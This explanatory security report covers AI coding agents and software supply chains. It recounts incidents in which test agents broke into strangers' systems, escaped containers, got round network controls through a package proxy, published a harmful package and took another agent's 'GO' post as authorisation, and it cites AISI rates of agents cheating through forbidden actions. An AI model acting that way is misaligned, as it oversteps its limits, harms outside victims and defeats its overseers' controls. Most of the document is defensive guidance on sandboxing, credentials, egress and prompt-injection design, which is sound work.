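Evidence about criminals comes mostly from companies that find their malware, because criminals don't publish transcripts. On 3 August, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon had blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source packages. Security companies' names for the group include Sapphire Sleet and BlueNoroff. Its members poisoned packages that developers already trusted and used generative AI to help disguise the malicious code. The article quotes the warning that generative AI "is already changing what malicious software packages look like". Attackers had also started to probe AI-based coding systems.

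This is weaker evidence of agents at work than the test incidents are. A person can ask a chatbot to disguise code, so disguised code doesn't imply that an agent chose the targets or ran the attack. It is also hard to tell from a finished package how it was written. If the claim is right, though, a scanner that recognises malware by its likeness to older samples will miss more of it.

An attack in late November 2026 put some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* calls it "AI-powered". By 1 December the government had not said who was behind it, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Neither article explains what the AI did or connects the attack with a software supply chain, so the attack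 cannot yet be classified. An attacker may have directed an agent, but the incident does not yet support the case for any particular defence.

### How far to trust the record

Most evidence about agents that exceed their tasks comes from the organisations that ran them, which hold the transcripts and decide what to search for and what to publish. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a correction that made its models look worse, but the correction also shows how unreliable a first account can be. In July, the company missed an incident in its search and gave a wrong explanation, and both errors were in its favour.

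Victims cannot reliably confirm these accounts. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, and other victims may not have noticed theirs. METR argues that independent researchers should lead, or at least review, investigations, with access to the models and the training data. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for such an investigation.

Companies that sell security products have the opposite incentive, because they gain when a threat looks large. They also see only what their own products and researchers detect, so the number of published cases of each kind is a bad guide to how common it is. For example, when an agent exceeds its task, a laboratory has the full transcript and can read it, whereas a criminal's agent leaves fragments on somebody else's server.

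The totals also overstate the number of independent cases. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in exercises from the same supplier, and Mythos 5 was responsible for both the PyPI package and most of AISI's 19 actions. Anthropic's later tests suggest that this model is unusually prone to such behaviour. In a simulation of the PyPI incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, wrote after Anthropic's July post that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The later cases strengthen the evidence for a pattern, though most of the incidents in it occurred during hacking tests.

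Milder misbehaviour is better established. In July AISI reported that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat on hacking exercises. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) says AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal, and that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of tests. AISI also reported that more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. It thinks the details of training matter more than raw ability, so a buyer can't assume that a stronger model will be safer or more dangerous.

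None of these percentages applies to ordinary use, because they mainly reflect how the tests were set up. Anthropic found break-ins in six of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. Part of the gap arises because AISI included actions that fell well short of a break-in. Also, most of Anthropic's runs probably never had a working internet connection, while all of AISI's did.

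The tests were riskier than a normal coding job because the agents had orders to attack something, the task was often very hard or impossible, and the safeguards were off. Anthropic found that, of its public safeguards, the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three main incidents, and the automatic checks in Claude Code, its coding agent, would have blocked two. This is reassuring about hacking, which these filters are built to recognise, but less so about a mistake in a release pipeline, where every command may look like routine work.

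### New threat, or old techniques at greater speed

Security professionals disagree about whether these incidents call for new thinking. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents were failures of containment, and that the outcome still depends on the basic precautions of the past three decades. A lot of evidence supports him. Claude got into its victims' systems through weak passwords, services that required no login and other well-known weaknesses. Even the previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents found in July were of familiar types.

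Most of the safeguards that worked were also ordinary ones. A maintainer read a proposed change and refused it, and PyPI's security systems removed a package. One member of the public who received a suspicious file from AISI's agent opened it in an isolated environment. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. Willison found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and no classifiers. On this view, the incidents are a reason to finish overdue security work, and companies should fix basics such as password security before buying special defences against AI.

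AISI disagrees, at least about the behaviour, which it calls "possible, sustained, and new". Axios quotes Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, telling his staff to remember the Hugging Face intrusion as "the first true AI safety incident". The best argument that these incidents are new concerns motive more than technique. Security planning usually starts from who might want to attack an organisation and what they would gain. An agent stuck on an exercise may attack anyone who seems to be blocking it from the answer, or anyone who installs its package. The security company that ran Mythos 5's package had no connection with the exercise, and the model had no information about it. The attack can also come from a respected laboratory or a government institute, whose traffic most defenders would have no reason to block.

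In December, AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. The models devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier test networks. If that continues, future incidents will no longer be limited to familiar techniques.

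The result has its own weaknesses because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows protections, a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended, and no security team was there to respond. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the tools and standards to protect organisations already exist and that only the urgency is new.

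For someone securing a pipeline or a hub, McKerchar and Haigh make the stronger case about which controls to use, because no incident described here required a new kind of defence. AISI is more convincing on whom to defend against. An organisation's own agents are now possible attackers, and a small project can no longer count on obscurity to protect it. Familiar security work also has to be done faster. Haigh advises fixing vulnerabilities in internet-connected systems within hours, while many organisations still plan in days.

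## Setting an agent's permissions and confining it

Any organisation that runs an agent has to decide in advance how much harm the agent could do if it gets stuck, makes a mistake or follows a stranger's instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, advises operators to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 requires these agencies to use that term for AI. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but it may also apply to companies that only use them.

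Suppose a company keeps its software in 40 private repositories and wants an agent to fix reported bugs. About 20 times a day, the agent takes a bug report, changes the code in one repository, runs the tests and opens a pull request. Customers write many of the reports, so a stranger can easily write text that the agent will read.

### List what the agent can reach

The quickest way to set up this agent is to run it on an engineer's laptop, under her account. The company should first compare what that account allows with what a bug fix needs.

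| Access | Under the engineer's account | Needed to fix one bug |
|---|---|---|
| Read | All 40 repositories, her files and her saved credentials | One repository and one bug report |
| Change | Any code she can write to, and the company's cloud settings | A new branch in one repository |
| Publish | New package versions, if her laptop holds a publishing token | Nothing |
| Reach over the network | The internet and the company's private network | A source of packages and the code host |

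The list of an agent's permissions has to include indirect access. A publishing token in a forgotten settings file lets the agent publish, even if nobody meant it to. Permission to open a pull request may also let the agent run code on the machine that tests it (see "Protecting the build and release pipeline").

The company can check the list against the 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. The document distinguishes between an agent with tools it doesn't need, a tool with more permissions than its task requires, and an agent that can take serious actions without approval. A tool for reading bug reports has the second problem if it logs in with an account that can also delete them.

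The company can give an agent very little access at first and add more when a job fails, or start with broad access and remove whatever the agent doesn't use. The second approach causes fewer interruptions, but it gives the agent excess access while the company knows least about its behaviour. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and leave the question open. For repetitive work such as fixing bugs, starting with little access is usually better because a refusal only delays the work. For more exploratory work, the company could try the agent on a copy of its systems that holds no real data or credentials.

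If the logs show the agent successfully using something that isn't on the list, then the list is wrong or a control has failed.

### Give the agent its own identity

An agent that uses an engineer's login can access everything she can, and the logs don't show which actions were the agent's and which were hers. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules this out and would instead give every agent its own identity. An agent working for the business acts under that identity alone. When it works for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, and the agent can do only what both are permitted to do.

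The bug-fixing agent works for the business, so it should normally act under its own identity and permissions. But if an engineer with write access to only five repositories asks it for a change, the request should work only on those five, even if the agent has write access to all 40. Otherwise she could use the agent to get around her own limits.

The extra identities take work to create, review and remove, so a small team may be tempted to give all its agents one account. Before the July intrusion, many of OpenAI's research workloads similarly shared a single credential for the package proxy. According to OpenAI, agents used a flaw in the proxy to turn this credential into an administrator's. Separate credentials would have made it easier to see which agent was exploiting the flaw and to shut out only that agent, though they would not have fixed the flaw itself.

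Existing standards cover much of what this step needs. Booth and colleagues list OAuth, which issues tokens for limited access to a service, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity. NIST has since published ten principles for agent identity, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent must have an identity traceable to whoever launched it, access that is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. The principles also separate the decision about what an agent may do from the agent's own decision about what to try.

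To test this step, the company can pick a recent change and try to find out which run of the agent made it and who asked for it. If the logs show only an engineer's name, or an account that several agents share, the step has failed.

### Issue narrow, short-lived credentials

The bug-fixing agent needs a token to upload its changes. The company could give it one token that works on all 40 repositories for 90 days. A rough measure of the exposure is the hours the token works multiplied by the number of repositories it opens, here 90 × 24 × 40 = 86,400 repository-hours.

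Alternatively, the company could issue a new token for each job, valid for one hour on one repository. With 20 jobs a day over the same 90 days, these tokens expose 20 × 90 = 1,800 repository-hours, 1/48 as many.

Most of this reduction comes from limiting each token to one repository, which alone reduces the exposure 40-fold. The shorter token lifetime reduces it only 1.2-fold, because 20 one-hour tokens still cover 20 hours of every day.

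But the total understates the benefit of short-lived tokens, since a thief may steal only one token. A long-lived token copied on its first day gives the thief up to 86,400 repository-hours, compared with at most one for a one-hour token. An attacker who stays on the agent's machine, however, can copy each new token as it arrives.

The measure also ignores what the token allows and how much the repository matters. A token that can only read an abandoned project counts the same as one that can change the company's main product. The measure doesn't account for how fast an attacker can act, either. In July, Hugging Face's production credentials were on the agents' message board within half an hour of the first leak, so an hour may be plenty of time for an attacker who is ready to use a token.

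The company must also decide whether the agent should hold the token. It can instead run a credential proxy outside the sandbox that adds the token to each outgoing request, so the agent never sees the token. According to Thakker, the strongest arrangements combine a proxy with short-lived tokens. For services that accept only a permanent key, a proxy is the only way to keep the key from the agent.

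However, a proxy that adds credentials to any request is dangerous because a hijacked agent can send harmful requests through it. Security engineers call such a proxy a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In this example, the proxy should add the token only to requests for the current job's repository. Thakker also warns against using one shared credential behind the proxy, which makes all agents look identical in the logs, and against storing the secrets on the agent's own machine.

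If the agent does hold a short-lived token, the company should check what else is stored with it. A refresh token, which obtains new tokens when old ones expire, undoes most of the benefit of a short lifetime. Thakker recommends tying each token to the machine that requested it, so that a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. Even a one-hour token can carry an administrator's rights. NIST wrote in August 2026 that organisations can already issue tightly scoped tokens, but that moving to a modern system doesn't in itself remove overly broad permissions.

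The company can easily test this step by trying to use a token copied from a finished job, a current token on another repository, and a current token from another machine. All three attempts should fail. A token in a log or configuration file also shows that something has gone wrong.

### Isolate the code the agent runs

The agent's tests run its own changes and other people's packages, so the company should assume that some of this code is hostile. Running it directly on the engineer's laptop is convenient but gives almost no protection. A container separates the code from other programs but shares the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can allow the code to escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system on simulated hardware and is usually harder to escape, though it takes longer to start and uses more memory.

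OpenAI's experience suggests that a container is too weak to confine a very capable agent. On 9 July, two of its agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine running their containers. One then tried to reach the internet. Separate network controls, the second layer of confinement, blocked it until it found a way around them through the package proxy, a supporting service.

After the incident, OpenAI described a design in which high-risk or untrusted code must run inside virtual machines. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster each have separate controls that restrict network access. Other controls are supposed to keep a compromised program from changing its own network limits, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. It intends the protection to hold even if one layer fails.

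This is a sensible response to what went wrong, but the evidence that it works is still weak. OpenAI's August report describes several of the changes as still under way and gives no results from attacks on the finished design. The company plans to have its own models test the boundaries continuously, because separate changes made over several days can combine to create an unintended gap.

NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents. The bug-fixing agent could run each job in a new virtual machine that the company deletes afterwards. This removes anything hostile that a package installed there, along with any notes or credentials the agent left behind. The company has to reinstall the packages for every job, but that is a small burden at 20 jobs a day. A single-use sandbox's isolation also depends on the services it connects to, as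 the message board on OpenAI's proxy showed.

Some developers will keep running agents on their own laptops. *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese news report by @IT on NIST's August post, lists strict container sandboxes among NIST's suggestions for this case. The sandbox should contain only the project, without the developer's home folder, browser data or saved credentials. A container like this gives less protection than a virtual machine, but it stops an ordinary hostile package from collecting every key on the laptop.

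The company can test isolation by placing a harmless file outside the sandbox and another inside a finished job's machine. If a later job can read either file, the isolation has failed.

### Limit outbound access, including indirect routes

An agent with open internet access can download whatever it needs, but it can also send stolen data anywhere or attack strangers' systems. Blocking known bad destinations helps little, since an attacker can set up a new one. An allowlist, which permits only named destinations, is much stricter. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using one where possible and sending all traffic through a monitored gateway. Cutting off network access entirely is safest. This works when the company can download everything a job needs beforehand, but a job that unexpectedly needs another package will fail.

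The bug-fixing agent needs network access only to download packages and upload its changes. An allowlist that covers the code host's whole website would still be too loose, because anyone can open an account there and receive data. The gateway should permit only the repository for the current job and only the kinds of request that the job requires. Even a read request can carry data out, for instance in the web address or a package name.

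In May, OpenAI's agents used a web cache, which let them fetch web pages, to create repositories on Hugging Face and set up a relay there to other websites. A service meant for reading the web should therefore refuse requests that change anything on a website. Such requests can be hard to identify, because some websites make changes in response to an ordinary page request.

Each permitted service also extends what the agent can reach, as OpenAI's package proxy did. The company should list every service that the sandbox can contact, then everything those services can contact, and continue until each path ends at the internet or at a system that connects to nothing further. The list should include shared storage, logging systems and private network links.

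In the example, the map would probably show the sandbox connecting to a package server, which connects to the public registries. The company could break this route by using two servers. One downloads approved packages from the registries and never accepts requests from agents. The other has no internet access and gives the agents read-only copies. An agent that takes over the second server still can't reach the internet through it. However, a job may have to wait if it needs a package nobody has approved.

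OpenAI's new rules follow the same reasoning. They bar high-risk workloads from accessing the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached service for specific tasks. Other research workloads can use that service, including to fetch live pages, only on a case-by-case basis.

To check that the limits work, the company can set up its own web server and try to contact it from inside the sandbox, both directly and through each supporting service. It should repeat the test whenever the network changes. Any contact shows that the limits have failed, as does traffic from a supporting service to a destination it has no reason to use.

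### Keep strangers' text from choosing actions

The controls described so far limit what a deceived agent can do. Developers can also design the agent so that text from strangers has less influence over its actions.

A well-known rule is that an agent should not combine untrusted input, private data and the ability to take external actions. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, fetch a secret and send it out. In June 2025 Simon Willison called a version of this combination the "lethal trifecta". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published that October, allows an agent at most two of the three in one session unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check. Meta's third element includes making changes as well as communicating externally.

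The bug-fixing agent has all three elements, because it reads customers' reports, works on private code and opens pull requests. The untrusted input is difficult to remove, because the agent would still read documentation and error messages from other people's packages even if staff rewrote every report. Removing the private data would work only for open-source projects. The outside action is the easiest to remove. The agent could save its changes as a file, and an ordinary program without a model could then check that they affect only the right repository and open the pull request.

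The rule mainly protects secrets, and Willison has pointed out that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm without access to private data. This is a serious gap in a supply chain, because an agent that follows a hostile bug report could add a weakness to the code without seeing any secrets, and everyone who installs the program would receive that weakness. Somebody still has to review the change before it is released.

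A stricter design fixes what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe a system called CaMeL, which uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a small program to carry it out. The second extracts facts from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks whether the security policy allows the action to use that data. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore give the program a wrong fact, but it can't add a step.

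An agent with the CaMeL defence completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of jobs such as handling email and making bank payments, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. That loss of seven percentage points is small in return for a guarantee, though the guarantee covers only what the policy forbids. The loss would probably be larger for coding, because an agent fixing a bug often can't plan its next step until it has read an error message, and the packages it runs can influence that message.

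Simpler versions of the same idea suit a pipeline better. A model without tools could turn each bug report into a short form, with the repository and type of fault chosen from fixed lists. A second model would work from the form and the company's own code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several such arrangements in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). These arrangements all give up some flexibility, and here the agent would lose details that a customer had described in her own words.

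Many products instead try to detect malicious text or train the model to ignore it. These methods limit an agent's usefulness less, but they hold up badly against an attacker who adapts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates close to zero. Such defences are worth having as an extra layer, but they do not justify giving an agent more access. NIST's identity principles likewise state that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

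The company can test its design by putting a harmless instruction in a bug report, such as a request to add a particular label. If the agent adds the label, strangers can choose at least some of its actions.

### Decide which actions need approval

Even with all these limits, some actions are too risky for an agent to take alone. Thakker recommends separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it, so that an agent's change goes through the same review as a person's. The bug-fixing agent could then edit and test code freely in its sandbox, while a person decides whether to merge each pull request. The agent still could not publish, and any request it made for a new network destination or permission would go to a named member of staff.

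Requiring a person to approve every command soon becomes unworkable. If each of the 20 daily jobs ran 50 commands, a reviewer would receive 1,000 requests a day. Spending ten seconds on each would take nearly three hours, and ten seconds is too short to understand an unfamiliar command. According to @IT, NIST compares the result to the fatigue people develop with repeated login prompts, which they start to accept without reading. NIST warns that relying heavily on approvals may also weaken accountability, because the record shows that a person consented to something she never considered.

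A company can instead approve a set of actions in advance, which NIST calls a "flight plan", and stop the agent when it departs from the plan. This works well for predictable jobs. The harness can enforce the plan with fixed rules, so neither a tired person nor a persuasive agent can change the result. For less predictable work, the company would have to approve a very broad plan or interrupt the agent often. A list of forbidden commands is easier to write, and Thakker considers a short one reasonable for a team that is just starting. But an agent can often get the same result with a command that isn't on the list.

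Another option is to have a second model review the agent's actions. It can check every request at any hour without getting tired and read far more context than a person would. But it may share the agent's blind spots, especially if both come from the same company, and text that deceived the agent may deceive it too. For example, one AI reviewer of the July records gave weight to other agents' approval of a deceptive pull request. A reviewing model should therefore see the original task and the exact action, and should ignore the agent's claim that somebody has approved it.

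OpenAI offers some evidence for using a second model to check an agent's actions. Its coding product, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which another model checks actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user about them. OpenAI ran this system on records from the July intrusion and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

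OpenAI's result is preliminary, and no outside group has confirmed it. The test used finished runs, so it can't show what the agents would have tried after a refusal. OpenAI also doesn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have blocked, which matters because users tend to switch off a check that interrupts them too often.

OpenAI also claims, again from its own preliminary experiments, that its public harness and standing instructions can cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the drop to ChatGPT's harness, while the technical report names ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. Neither document gives the number of runs, and the phrase "can drop over 100x" does not specify how often the drop was that large.

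If the figure is right, a good harness is worth having, but it can't replace the other controls. About 700 agents joined the July attack, and a hundredth of them would still be seven agents. A single agent found both the leaked user tokens and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

No published trial seems to have compared people with a reviewing model on the same requests, so nobody can say which catches more bad ones. For the bug-fixing agent, it makes sense to have a second model check the many routine actions and refuse those that look wrong, so that people have enough time to examine the few that would be hard to undo.

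Approval for an action, whoever gives it, has to arrive by a route that agents can't write to. During the July intrusion, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that an automatic message from the harness can have the same effect.

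The company can test its reviewers by occasionally adding a request they should refuse. If people approve almost everything within seconds, their approval has stopped working as a control. The company should test a reviewing model the same way, and also check whether the agent gets a refused action approved by describing it differently.

### What OWASP and NIST guidance covers so far

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, has a more complete list of risks, including hijacked goals, misused tools, abuse of identity and privilege, compromised supply chains and rogue agents. It also extends the principle of least privilege to "least agency", which means giving a system no more autonomy than its task needs. An ordinary script is the best choice for some jobs. The company in the example doesn't need an agent to open a pull request once the changes are ready, and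 a script can't follow instructions hidden in a bug report.

A reviewer can use a list of risks to decide which questions to ask, but not to determine whether a particular sandbox or token is safe. NIST's work may eventually be more useful for that, though much of it remains unfinished. More than 600 responses to the February concept paper helped shape NIST's ten identity principles. According to Biometric Update, NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all of them, and a practical guide is still to come. Booth and colleagues name software development and deployment as a possible example for that guide, but their initial project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, which a model hub has to deal with.

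NIST also publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, and is preparing versions of it for AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* includes plans for single agents and groups of agents, but by 20 October 2026 it listed no draft of either. A supplier that claims its agent meets NIST's requirements should therefore be able to say which document it means and how it tested each control.

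The joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is more specific about isolation and network limits. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance's monitoring advice leaves out identities, tokens and the standing permissions that users give to outside applications. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has an interest in finding such gaps. Still, the July agents relied heavily on stolen credentials, and such an attack can look like normal activity to a victim who monitors only programs and network traffic.

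## Checking the packages an agent installs

The bug-fixing agent's sandbox can reach only a package source and the code host, but a bad package can still come through the permitted source. The agent may invent a package name that an attacker has registered. It may choose a malicious package because somebody wrote its documentation to influence models. Or it may request a genuine package but receive a release that an attacker has tampered with. Even without an attacker, an agent can pick an old version with a known vulnerability.

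### Names that models invent

A model writes package names the way it writes any other text, so it sometimes produces a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who publishes a package under that name can run code on the machine of anyone who installs it. This is usually called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

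The best-known measurement of how often models invent package names is now mostly out of date. In a study presented at USENIX Security in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. About 19.7% of the packages that the models recommended did not exist. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten reruns. This repetition makes the attack practical because an attacker can find out in advance which names a model is likely to suggest.

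Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026. Each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it mentioned. DeepSeek's open model now does about as well as the others, but the best of the five only matches the best model of 2024. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered just one of them could reach customers of several AI companies.

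Churilov also corrected his earlier figures. His first list of shared names included 26 that were correct import names for packages registered under a different name, as sklearn is for scikit-learn. A company that writes its own check could easily make the same mistake and block good code.

Most package names that models invent have so far only caused installations to fail. Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

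These models had no tools. An agent that can query the registry will notice that a package is missing and can look for the right one, but Churilov did not test such agents, and it remains unclear how much the lookup reduces the problem. The lookup stops helping once an attacker has registered the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a developer's own machine and found that half of the suspect names were already on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A classifier flagged those lookalikes, so some may be false alarms, but checking only that a package exists would have let them all through.

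Models make a similar mistake with code repositories. According to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), models given only a repository's name guessed the wrong owner for 92% of recently popular GitHub projects, and coding assistants acted on such guesses. Developers should therefore give an agent the repository's full address.

An invented name can also spread through copying. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced one such name, react-codeshift, to an October 2025 change in which somebody added 47 AI-written skills to a public repository, apparently without reviewing them. At least two of the skills contained instructions for agents to run the nonexistent tool. The name seems to combine two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By January 2026, react-codeshift appeared in 237 repositories, mostly direct copies of the first and none prominent.

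Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name himself with an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because scanners and mirrors fetch every new package. Downloads of an unused package then usually drop to zero, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, though download counts don't identify the downloader and his figures cover only five further days.

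Aikido describes an earlier experiment that drew far more traffic. Another researcher uploaded an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that kept appearing in model output, and counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the incorrect install command into one of its public projects.

### Documentation written to appeal to models

An attacker doesn't have to wait for a model to make a mistake. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that Pezo's company, ReversingLabs, calls PromptMink and attributes to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. Over seven months the group published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, mostly for developers of cryptocurrency software.

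The packages came in two layers. The first layer was bait, made up of packages that did something useful, had long and boastful documentation, and contained no malicious code. They depended on many other packages, most of them popular and genuine, but including one from the second layer that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the malicious packages on 7 October 2025, the attackers published a replacement the same day and made the bait packages depend on it. The bait packages could therefore keep building a reputation while the malicious ones were removed and replaced.

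In February 2026, a change co-authored by Claude Opus added one of the bait packages to a crypto-trading agent, which exposed its users' wallets. ReversingLabs also found a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which a bot mentioned using the same package.

Pezo concludes from the documentation and these two cases that AI agents may have been the real targets. He also writes that the packages deceived agents more successfully than people, but he gives no comparison, and people who were deceived may leave fewer public traces. ReversingLabs sells package scanning and recommends its own tools. Even so, the two-layer structure is well documented, and a review that checks only the package the agent asked for will miss the attack.

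However, Pezo points out that an attacker can test documentation on a model before publishing it. Such testing is much harder with human victims.

### Tampered releases and old versions

On 31 March 2026, attackers used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript package with more than a hundred million downloads a week. These versions installed a dependency that gave the attackers remote control of the victim's machine. The first infection came about 89 seconds after publication, according to a timeline by the security company Huntress that Heffner cites. Checking the package's name or publisher would not have helped, since both were genuine. Those checks would not have helped in the TanStack compromise either (see "Protecting the build and release pipeline").

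Old versions cause less obvious problems. In the preliminary study from *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities somewhat more often than people, who did so 1.64% of the time. A patched version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Overall, the agents' changes introduced 924 vulnerabilities and fixed 826, whereas people's changes introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. The agents may have had different tasks, so this doesn't prove that they are worse than people at the same work.

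*YUL* suggests that agents choose outdated package versions when they write version numbers from memory. It gave two agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, without mentioning any package. In runs where the agent added the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version 29% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39%. Neither did so in any npm or PyPI run, because they mostly used commands that look up the newest version. No such command exists for GitHub Actions, the ready-made steps used in release pipelines, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory and were out of date every time. An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, but the pattern suggests that agents should add packages with a command rather than type the version themselves.

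### Check the name and its history

A program in the harness should check every package and block the installation if the check fails, because an agent can easily ignore an instruction to verify packages itself. Bagmar and Saraf built such a program for pip commands. It blocks misspelled or nonexistent package names, untrusted sources, and versions with known vulnerabilities, and it stopped 10 of their 11 attack scenarios. It doesn't check packages that an agent writes directly into the project's dependency file. YUL checks that file as well. In one trial, the researchers told Claude to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. Claude complied, and YUL blocked the change.

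After confirming that a package exists, the program should check how old it is, who publishes it, whether it links to a real source repository, and whether the registry has ever removed malware under that name. It should refuse a package published last week with a name one letter away from a popular one. The program has to repeat these checks on every dependency, or a two-layer campaign, in which a harmless-looking package pulls in a malicious one, will get through.

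A person should approve any package that the company has never used. This may be manageable. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests by agents added a new dependency. The benchmark study counted many more additions in related data, so the real share could be higher. Neither count includes packages that an agent installs to try something and never commits. Adebayo cites Bloom Security's figure of 0.3 to 1.2 installations per agent per day, or 30 to 120 a day for a hundred agents. At that rate, people can review packages that are new to the company but not every installation.

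The wording of a refusal can also affect whether an agent follows it. DeepSeek's model sometimes mistook YUL's corrections for a prompt injection, and in one run it insisted that the newest version did not exist. Its harness had passed on the message without identifying its source. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from the user's own checks, and Claude followed them without voicing suspicion.

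### Pin versions and hashes

A dependency file often accepts a range of versions, so the same command can install different code later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a harmless script named a dependency without fixing its version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong because the malicious version did not exist yet. The script would later have fetched that version without any change to its own files.

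Pinning prevents this by naming one exact version. Indirect dependencies need pinning too, so most package managers can write a lockfile, which lists every package in the project with its version and usually its hash. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If somebody swaps in a different file with the same name and version, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails. A hash check would probably also have rejected the false container image in OpenAI's package proxy, provided the agents could not edit the expected hash.

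The build and release pipeline should install exactly what the lockfile lists and stop if it can't. An agent may propose changes to the lockfile, but somebody needs to review them like any other code change.

Pinning a package to one version doesn't check whether that version is safe. A company that pins a malicious version will install it every time, and one that never updates its pins will end up running versions with known vulnerabilities. YUL cites He and colleagues, who argue that pinning alone can't defend against supply-chain attacks.

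### Stop packages from running code during installation

Blocking install scripts removes one of the easiest ways to attack through a package. npm's installer now blocks them by default, but the company running the agent should keep the list of exceptions where the agent can't edit it. For Python, the closest equivalent is to accept only prebuilt packages, which pip can unpack without running the publisher's build code.

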